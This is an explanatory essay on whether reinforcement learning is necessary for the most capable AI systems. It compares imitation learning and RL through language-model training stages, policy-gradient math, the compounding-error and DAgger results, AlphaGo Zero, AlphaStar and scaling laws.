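# Is reinforcement learning necessary for the most capable AI systems?

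## What imitation learning and reinforcement learning are, and what "necessary" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models in two ways. *Imitation learning* trains a model to reproduce recorded behaviour, such as human text or an expert's moves in a game. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) lets the model act, gives it a reward, and changes it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For years, imitation made up almost all of a language model's training. Since 2024, developers have also used a great deal of RL to train the strongest models, mostly on tasks like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Researchers disagree about whether the most capable systems need RL or only benefit from it.

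The disagreement persists because the leading models have all had both kinds of training, so RL's contribution has to be inferred. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from a Carnegie Mellon group, lists the obstacles: the text collections are opaque, researchers seldom examine the middle of the training process, and RL interacts with prior knowledge that nobody has measured. The group therefore built a controlled setting where it could vary one stage at a time. On hard problems unlike those in training, a model that got some extra imitation training and then RL beat a model that got RL alone by 10.8%, on the same training budget. The value of the RL depended on the imitation training before it, so it is hard to say what share of the ability came from RL.

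### How developers build a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection, mostly from the internet, and becomes a *base model*. *Mid-training* follows, which is still imitation but on less text from chosen fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics and code, and is meant to prepare the model for RL. The texts contain examples of habits such as checking a result, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts, which RL can then strengthen. The guide cites the OctoThinker experiment, in which one RL recipe produced strong gains on Qwen, whose mid-training included plenty of reasoning, but failed on Llama, whose mid-training did not.

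*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the imitation on a small set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Sharma's Stanford lecture *The Post-Training Frontier* (2026) describes its purpose as enabling the model to follow human intent. RL usually comes last. In its older form, RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In *verifiable-reward RL* (RLVR), a program checks the outcome, for instance by comparing an answer with a known one or running tests. The computing is split between a generator, which produces *rollouts* (complete attempts at a task), and a trainer, which updates the model on them.

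That last description comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models whose training recipe the Allen Institute for AI has published. The shared base went through pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer documents, and SFT on worked reasoning. The reasoning model then had a round of preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) followed by RLVR. The developers also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data, some of it for SFT, so the imitation stages imitated machine-generated text as well as human writing. They removed RL problems that the model already solved too often to learn much from. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the models, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that at this size "neither SFT nor RL is all you need".

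This order is common but not required. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) includes an experiment with RL straight from the base model. The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of RL famous, went through a small round of SFT, then RL, then SFT on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, then RL again. Because the second round of SFT imitated outputs of a model trained with RL, it is even harder to separate the contributions of imitation and RL.

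### What each kind of training changes

At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability. This is the *cross-entropy* loss. Averaged over text that the model did not train on, it is called *log-perplexity* or pretraining loss, and lower is better. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. SFT uses the same formula on its smaller set of examples.

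The basic RL update, the *policy gradient*, looks like this:

change in parameters = η · (1/M) Σᵢ Zᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

The model receives a prompt x and writes M attempts, y₁, y₂ and so on. The term ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make attempt yᵢ more likely, η sets the size of the step, and the weight Zᵢ depends on the reward. In the oldest version, the REINFORCE algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, the weight is the reward itself, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This works because ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, so averaging reward times ∇ log p over the model's own samples gives the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest.

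The two formulas have a lot in common. Davis and Recht (2025) observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most RL on language models looks like supervised learning, "with the catch" that the model itself generates the outputs. An example best shows how much that catch matters.

Suppose a model is trained to imitate a recorded solution to "What is 17 × 6?", which reads "60 + 42 = 102", with each number treated as one token. After reading "60 +", the model gives 42 a probability of 0.5, and it gives every other token in the solution 0.99. Imitation learning produces a separate correction at each token, in proportion to how far the recorded token's probability falls short of 1. The correction is therefore fifty times as strong at "42", where the model was unsure, as at any other token, and it includes the right answer to that step.

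RL uses a checker that compares the model's final answer with 102, and needs no recorded solution. Suppose the model writes four attempts: "60 + 42 = 102", "60 + 42 = 112", "60 + 48 = 108" and "60 + 36 = 96". GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and the same weight applies to every token in an attempt. In "60 + 42 = 112", the update therefore pushes down the correct 42 along with the wrong sum. Comparing attempts partly corrects this. The opening 60 appears in all four, so its weights cancel exactly, while the 42 appears in one correct and one wrong attempt, for a net weight of +1.15. But no signal identifies the addition as the error in the second attempt, and an attempt that made two errors and still reached 102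 would get full reward.

If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model stays as it was. Davis and Recht treat this as a hard constraint. If neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, they argue, no refinement of the policy gradient will help. RL needs some success to amplify, and much of the dispute is about whether amplifying it creates an ability or only brings out one the model already had (*elicitation*). One way to test this is to give the base model many tries at each problem.

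### Three claims behind one word

"RL is necessary" can be the practical claim that developers could not have built today's best models without it. Every leading laboratory uses RL, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that RL is worth its cost, but another method might achieve the same results for more money. Better evidence would come from training a leading model without RL, spending the money saved on more imitation learning, and measuring the gap in capability. A model that matched the best ones without any RL in its own training or in the production of its training data would refute the claim.

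The claim that reinforcement learning is necessary can also mean that, in principle, no amount of text or computing power would lift a purely imitative model above a certain ceiling. Experiments on current models bear on this only indirectly, because a base model that fails today might succeed with a hundred times the data, or with data nobody has collected, such as a full record of how experts think. Support would have to come from an argument that recorded behaviour lacks something learners need, or from a task on which results stay flat while pretraining loss keeps falling. If results improved steadily instead, that would count against a ceiling, at least for that task.

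Another claim is that even RL, as developers now apply it to language models, is not enough. The evidence for this is an ability that stays missing as the amount and variety of RL grow. One candidate is *continual learning*, the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills after initial training. People who make this claim are often the firmest believers in some other kind of RL. For example, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, wrote in the discussion under the 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* of having come to believe that RL was necessary for dangerous levels of capability. Byrnes added that RLHF didn't count because it is just a fine-tuning step, whereas RL is far more central in the brain.

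That essay's use of the word "plateau" can also mislead. It defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects language models to level off before they can transform the world, and Byrnes claimed the label. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note standing by the essay but regretting the word. Byrnes pointed out that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since Stockfish 18 crushes Stockfish 17, which crushes Stockfish 16, but they still won't take over the world. Byrnes had meant that language models might keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter enough to keep the models from being transformative. One could call that a plateau in the sense that a chess engine would level off at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia.

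The correction is a good one. Whether a merged score flattens depends on what the test-maker included, so a rising average can't refute the claim that some particular ability is out of reach. But that claim can't be tested until somebody names the ability. Byrnes declined to argue the case in the essay, partly out of worry that public discussion could speed up dangerous AI. That may be sensible, but it leaves readers with little to check.

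### Where the line runs

Several common methods sit between imitation and RL, and how one sorts them can decide the argument before it starts.

Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts is the easiest method to place. The model tries each problem several times, a checker discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls this method, RAFT, "arguably the most basic RL algorithm", though it looks like imitation. Davis and Recht show that plain REINFORCE maximises the probability of a correct answer, RAFT approximately maximises its logarithm, and GRPO the arcsine of its square root. These three quantities rise and fall together, so the methods have closely related goals.

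Xiong and colleagues also found that RAFT and GRPO gave similar results. On three sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model averaged 23.6% before training, 52.3% with RAFT, 56.1% with a refined RAFT and 56.3% with GRPO. GRPO also raised a small instruction-trained Llama model from 13.1% to 28.4%, so Llama models can improve with RL. RAFT learned faster at the start, but its answers soon lost their variety and GRPO overtook it. RAFT can also be sensitive to how many correct attempts it trains on. *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, reports a score of 51.2 for a version that used every correct attempt and 67.2 for one limited to five per problem, because without the limit, successes on easy problems flooded the training set. RAFT is still a form of RL, since a reward selects among the model's own attempts.

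Training on good examples from elsewhere is harder to classify. Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that it is RL, because it maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are sparse. The model's expected reward equals the average reward over another source's attempts, with each reward multiplied by u, the ratio of the model's probability for that attempt to the source's. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, the expected reward is never less than a constant plus the average of reward times log p, where p is the model's probability for the attempt. Maximising that average is the same as SFT on the examples that earned a reward. Using u as a weight gives a tighter bound, and a model trained that way reached 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

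The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) objects that a bound does not make the two updates exactly equivalent. The bound also loosens as the model moves away from the source of the data, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes in summarising the method, and the dispute is about behaviour far from the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the relationship more clearly by treating ordinary SFT as the special case in which every reward is +1 and the data stay fixed, whatever the model does. The model therefore never tries anything or gets feedback on its own attempts. If this counted as RL, so would pretraining on well-chosen text, and asking whether RL is necessary would make no sense.

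Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method of preference tuning, trains a model to widen the gap in probability between a better answer and a worse one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF without RL algorithms, and that it has come out "a hair behind" RL methods in comparisons. One likely reason is that the answers it trains on usually come from earlier or different models. Byrnes considers DPO closer to imitation, and some would say the same of RLHF. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) argues that RLHF implicitly imitates the preference data, and Panchenko, in *RLHF without RL*, reports doubts about whether RLHF is RL at all, because it gathers no new data from outside the model. The source of the answers is again the best guide, so DPO on a fixed set of pairs belongs with imitation,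 and DPO on fresh pairs from the current model belongs with RL.

The remaining case is *distillation*, in which one model trains by imitation on another's outputs. Suppose a company trains a model with RLVR, the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer) end up on the internet, and a rival fine-tunes on them. Byrnes's rule counts the rival's training as RL, even though the training itself is imitation. For the practical claim, the rule is clearly right, since the rival's model exists only because someone else did the RL. For the claim about a ceiling, the same case favors imitation, because distillation worked well in 2024 and 2025, so imitation can pass on this kind of reasoning once a record of it exists. The open question is whether anyone could produce such a record without RL.

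## Imitation and trial and error before language models, 1989 to 2022

Researchers in robotics and games compared imitation with trial and error long before large language models existed. The comparison was easier there because a self-driving van either stays on the road or leaves it, and a game ends with a winner. The arguments that an imitator's mistakes compound and that human data limits what a model can learn both come from that work, and both are part of today's dispute.

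### Learning to drive from a driver

In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, an engineer records the situations an expert faces and the action the expert takes in each, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation. Pretraining a language model fits this description, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

The classic example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first version learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road images rather than from a human driver, because Dean Pomerleau judged in *ALVINN* (1989) that real images would be too hard to collect in enough variety. Each image was labelled with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After half an hour of training, the network could drive the van along a 400-metre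 path through a wood at half a metre per second. Engineers at the same university had needed many months to get similar results from hand-designed image processing.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau described the next version of the network, which trained on the live camera picture and the direction in which a person was steering at that moment. After the person had driven for five minutes at about four miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

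Recordings of good driving made poor training data because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road and so never shows how to recover after drifting towards the edge. A network that steers for itself will drift sooner or later, so Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each picture by up to 1.25 metres and rotated it by up to six degrees, which gave 14 extra views from a badly placed van. It then paired each view with the steering that would take the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

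This worked because geometry determines how the view and the right steering change when a van moves sideways. Most tasks have no such formula. For example, no formula gives the best next line of a proof after a correct step has been changed.

An imitator can also learn the right actions from the wrong cues. One of Pomerleau's networks learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It swerved from side to side when driving in the other direction, because it relied on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

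### How one mistake becomes many

Two decades later, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how bad the drift can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure). The learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, which is the error rate an engineer would measure on held-out recordings. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the learner would make about Tε of them. Ross and Bagnell proved that the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

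The reasoning is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Let εₜ be the learner's error rate at step t of the expert's runs, so that the εₜ add up to Tε. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, and so it is in a state that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that the learner may be somewhere the recordings never covered. In the worst case it pays the full cost at step t and at every later step, which is T − t + 1 steps in all. Adding up the possibilities gives

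extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a student who answers 100 unrelated questions gets about one wrong. The bound for the imitator is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which means that every step could fail. This bound is pessimistic because its derivation rounds up twice. If the learner has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers, the chance of at least one mistake in the run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the expected number of bad steps is about 37.

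A milder case is closer to what a language model does. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the model's own output. The paper's formula fits a sequence of two symbols in which one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until another mistake makes them right again. With the same numbers, it gives 29 expected mistakes.

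| Steps (T), with ε = 0.01 | Mistakes without consequences (Tε) | A later mistake undoes an earlier one | No recovery at all | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 901 | 10,000 |

Lengthening a run from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the mistakes by 55 in the milder case and 70 in the harsher one. Growth then slows, because a run can't have more bad steps than total steps. A learner that never recovers from a mistake would have to match the expert about 99.98% of the time to average one bad step in a hundred.

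All of this depends on how long a mistake lasts. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) advises treating T as the number of steps over which one mistake can propagate, not the total number of decisions. For a driver who is back in lane three steps after a mistake, T is three. A language model may write tens of thousands of tokens in one answer, but T is small if the model soon notices a wrong line and fixes it. The worked solutions with checking and backtracking that developers put into mid-training data can therefore teach a model to recover from its mistakes, as Pomerleau's shifted pictures taught his driving network.

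### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem by collecting the expert's advice in the places where the learner ends up. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. Then the learner drives, and at every step the expert says what the right action would have been. Only the learner's actions take effect, so the run goes wherever its mistakes lead. The engineer adds the expert's answers to the earlier data, trains a new learner on all of it, and repeats the process.

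With DAgger, if the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the learner itself visits, and one wrong action followed by expert play adds at most u to the loss, the total extra loss is at most uTε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 1 when u is 1, and 5 when each mistake adds as much loss as five bad steps. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the bound is back at 100, so DAgger helps only where the expert could have recovered from the mistake.

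Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human demonstrated the steering, and the learner was a linear function of the pixels. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike. Bagnell says it failed three or four times per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

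In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a good distance, so its recordings never covered standing right in front of a pipe. DAgger's player covered an average of about 3,000 units in stages about 4,250 units long. DAgger's gain over cloning was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model used its guess at the previous letter to help read the next. Accuracy was 82% with each letter read on its own, 83.6% with cloning and 85.5% with DAgger. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, so errors had little room to spread.

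Bagnell concludes that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". The learner has to try, and somebody has to correct it. In DAgger, an expert does this by naming the right action, without any reward. The compounding-error argument therefore shows that learning from a fixed set of recordings can go badly, and it supports using on-policy data, meaning data from the learner's own behaviour. It doesn't show that the learner needs a reward.

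The method needs an available expert who knows the right action in every odd state the learner reaches. Its guarantee is relative to that expert's performance, so it does not ensure that the learner will surpass the expert.

### A smaller gap than it seemed

In 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the view, held by many researchers for years, that the quadratic bound means behaviour cloning is inherently worse on long tasks. The central change in their analysis was to count complete runs instead of single steps.

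In a simplified case, the learner chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert, and keeps only a candidate that agrees with every recording. If a bad candidate departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction δ of complete runs, the chance that it matches the expert in all n recorded runs is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δn). With N candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N·e^(−δn), regardless of the number of steps in each run.

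If N is a million, about 1,850 recorded runs are enough to be 99% sure that the surviving candidate departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs. A run that departs from the expert adds at most T to the loss, so the average extra loss is at most 1 for 100 steps and at most 10 for 1,000 steps. This bound grows linearly with the number of steps, as with DAgger, but this method doesn't require consulting the expert again.

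Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds, but it takes the per-step error rate ε as given, whereas the newer analysis is about what ε will be after training. Longer recordings give more chances to rule out a bad candidate policy, so ε falls as T grows, which cancels one of the two factors of T. Foster, Block and Misra proved the general result for large classes of policies, including neural networks, when cloning minimises the logarithmic loss, as pretraining does. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert online cannot do better in the worst case.

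Their main condition is that some setting of the model reproduces the expert exactly, which researchers call *realizability*. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that this is often impossible in practice. For instance, a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. Robotics researchers also often train walking robots to imitate an expert that has information available only in a simulator. Bagnell had already called the assumption far too strict in general. It probably fails in the racing game too, because a linear function of a few hundred pixels is unlikely to match a person's steering exactly. That would explain why extra laps didn't help.

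Language models are an in-between case. They are large enough to represent a great deal, and they train with the right loss on far more text than any robot has demonstrations. But the people who wrote that text had often looked something up, run an experiment or thought for a week first, and the model trains only on what they wrote down. Where the missing steps matter, more text of the same kind may not remove the resulting error.

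### Go with and without human games

A learner that imitates an expert perfectly is still no better than the expert. Researchers used games to test whether trial and error could go further, and the best-known results came from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was trained by both imitation and RL. Its developers first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games on an online server. It predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, while the best earlier result from other groups was 44.4%. The developers then used RL to improve a copy of the network, which played against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, so RL added strength that imitation had not supplied.

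The full program also used *tree search*, which explored many possible continuations before each move. Inside the search, the imitation network did better than its stronger RL copy. The developers suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on a single best one. The RL copy's games were still used to train the second network, which estimated which player was winning.

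The following year DeepMind dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started AlphaGo Zero from random play, with only the rules. Its single network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. In every position of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. The share of simulations that each move attracts gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour stronger moves than p does. When the game ends, the winner is z, either +1 or −1. Training then reduces

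loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The sum at the end is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, with the search's preferences in the place of the human's next move. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates a stronger version of itself, then uses the improved network to search better, and repeats. It still counts as RL on the test of where the data comes from, since the program generates its own examples and the result of the game supplies the reward. Whether a model could imitate this way of learning, and not only its results, is a separate argument.

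After three days of training on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. This score is weaker evidence against the need for human data than it looks, because the new program also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately on a fixed set of games, measuring strength in Elo points. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. One change to the network added over 600 points, and another added around 600 more. Together, the two gains equal most of the 1,446-point gap between the older program and the final AlphaGo Zero.

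AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used human games and hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11 and was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858. Human data evidently didn't prevent superhuman play when RL followed it, though the program that started without it was somewhat stronger.

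Silver and colleagues also trained a second network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, purely to predict human moves. It was stronger at the start and remained better at predicting what professionals would play and which of them would win, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. A perfect predictor of human play would blunder as often as people do, and avoiding those blunders would lower its prediction score. In the 2016 work, small gains in prediction had brought large gains in strength, but only imitation networks were being compared. That relationship did not hold when one of the networks learned from winning.

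During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up early, only late in training. The developers wrote that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on the performance of a system trained to copy it. Silver and Hassabis gave a more practical motive in their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), writing that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable.

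A good part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. Without search, its trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo with its search (3,144) and more than 2,100 points below the same network with search. A language model that writes its answer in one pass is more like the network without search, a difference that comparisons with AlphaGo Zero often leave out.

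DeepMind then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on methods built for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero handled all three games with a single design and slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, even though it did not use the symmetries of the Go board. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero, which had learned through self-play which positions were worth examining, searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program.

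### Where trial and error needed a start

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map, was harder to learn from scratch. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, began by imitating human games, mostly from players in about the top fifth of the rankings. The imitation-only version was better than 84% of ranked players, about the level of the people it had copied. After RL against a pool of other versions of itself, the final program was better than 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races.

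RL improved AlphaStar greatly, but the program still relied on its imitation training. During RL, the developers penalised it for moving too far from the imitation policy, because random exploration would almost never find a sensible strategy. The result supports the claims that RL took the program beyond the human play it had imitated and that RL needed this imitation as a starting point.

In Minecraft, RL also depended on human examples at first. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model by imitation on about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing, then fine-tuned it by RL until it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe. RL from a random start earned almost no reward. This was the closest precursor to the way today's language models are trained, first on a large body of internet data and then with rewards. In early 2023, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their program DreamerV3 had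 collected diamonds with no human examples.

DreamerV3 did get help from a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, and from modified controls that no longer required holding down a key for a long time to break a block. Some people see imitation as a temporary aid that researchers eventually remove. Go and Minecraft fit this pattern, although DreamerV3's milestones still supplied human knowledge about how to find diamonds, as rewards instead of demonstrations.

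### Imitators that outplay their models

An imitator can outperform the people it imitates, even with no reward in training. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict moves using only records of chess games between weak players, rated up to 1,000. The model played at a rating of roughly 1,500.

A model can play better than the players it imitates, depending on how it picks its moves. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move, and the other 60% are spread evenly over three different blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies and draws its moves at random from them finds the good move 40% of the time. An engineer can raise that share by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, and the good move's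 share rises to 57%. At 0.1 the power is 10, and the share is 99.7%. The model then almost always plays the move that would win a vote among the players, and such a vote can choose better moves than any one of them if their mistakes differ.

Shared mistakes don't average out. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, lowering the temperature makes the model fall into it nearly every time. Averaging also gives no weight to a good move that none of the players has considered. The gain can therefore run out. A third model that Zhang and colleagues trained, on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass its sources. Averaging can make an imitator better than the individuals in its data, but it gives no reason to expect discoveries like AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences, which no human game contained.

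A chess model by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind, also from 2024, looks like a more serious counter-example. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess without searching ahead. It was trained purely by imitation, on about 15 billion examples that the researchers made by having Stockfish evaluate the possible moves in positions from ten million human games.

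So the skill came from Stockfish, which evaluates positions by searching ahead through enormous numbers of them. By then it also used a neural network trained partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, an open recreation of AlphaZero that learned by self-play. The experiment is therefore distillation from a system that relied on both search and RL. It shows that a network can learn most of a grandmaster's skill by imitation and apply it in a single forward pass. It gives little evidence about whether human games alone could have been enough, since the 15 billion evaluations had to be computed by a machine.

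### What games supply

AlphaGo Zero needed the rules of Go, which gave it a perfect simulator where it could try a move, see the consequences and take the move back. The rules also determined who had won. At about 0.4 seconds a move, the program could play millions of games in days. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and the larger AlphaGo Zero trained on roughly 160 times as many. Someone who wants to train a model to run a company or treat patients has no such simulator. They may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and the people involved may not agree on the answer.

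Mathematics and programming, where developers mostly use RLVR, come closest to games, but their checks measure success less completely than a Go score does. Code can pass its tests and still be unreadable, and faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer.

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. A Go program playing a copy of itself wins about half of its games at every stage, from random moves to superhuman play, so it always has some successes to reinforce and some failures to discourage. In mathematics, a model's answers can be checked, but a problem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the model's ability. If the problem is too hard, every attempt fails and RL has no successes to reinforce.

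## When prediction alone seemed enough, 2018 to 2024

In 2016, while AlphaGo was making RL famous, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave it a minor part in the future of AI. He told a conference that if intelligence is a cake, the bulk of it is unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), the icing is supervised learning and the cherry is RL. The analogy spread quickly through the field, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019).

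The image was based on estimates of how much information each kind of learning supplies. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, estimated that RL feedback supplies a few bits for some samples, while labelled examples supply 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Predicting one part of the input from the rest supplies millions of bits, though LeCun warned that the bits from prediction were unreliable. A machine with many parameters needs a lot of information to set them, so most of it has to come from prediction.

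LeCun was thinking mainly of video, but his reasoning fits text well. Nobody has to label text, and every token gives the model a correction, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit for a whole answer. LeCun never concluded that text would be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that before leaving Meta in 2025 he was still saying that larger language models alone would not reach human level.

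### Scaling laws

Researchers became more confident in prediction once they could forecast its progress. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the pretraining loss L falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

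L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of text, as long as nothing else limits the model's performance. The exponents are small, so each improvement takes a large increase in scale.

| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% of before | about 9,000 times |
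| Training text | 0.095 | 94% | about 1,500 times |
| Computation | 0.050 | 97% | about 1,000,000 times |

These returns were poor but dependable. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero. A company could estimate what a very expensive training run would achieve before paying for it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It included a constant for the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because some of any text is unpredictable.

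The laws also covered how to divide a larger computing budget between model size and training text, but the first recommendation was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues favored putting most of the budget into bigger models. Under their formula, a model trained with 100 times the computation should be about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind then trained over 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that model size and text should grow equally, which means ten times as much of each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much text, and clearly outperformed it. The correction gave developers better models for the same money, but it also meant they would run through the world's supply of text much sooner.

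### What GPT-3 could do without reinforcement learning

Lower loss is useful only if it brings new abilities. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested whether it does, using GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, while the largest comparable models had grown from about 100 million in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. GPT-3 had no fine-tuning and no RL. The researchers gave it tasks by putting a description and usually a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continued the text.

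With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right. Memorization doesn't explain the difference, since only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in the training text, and GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. GPT-3 scored 65% on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, against 57% for the average applicant. Readers who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

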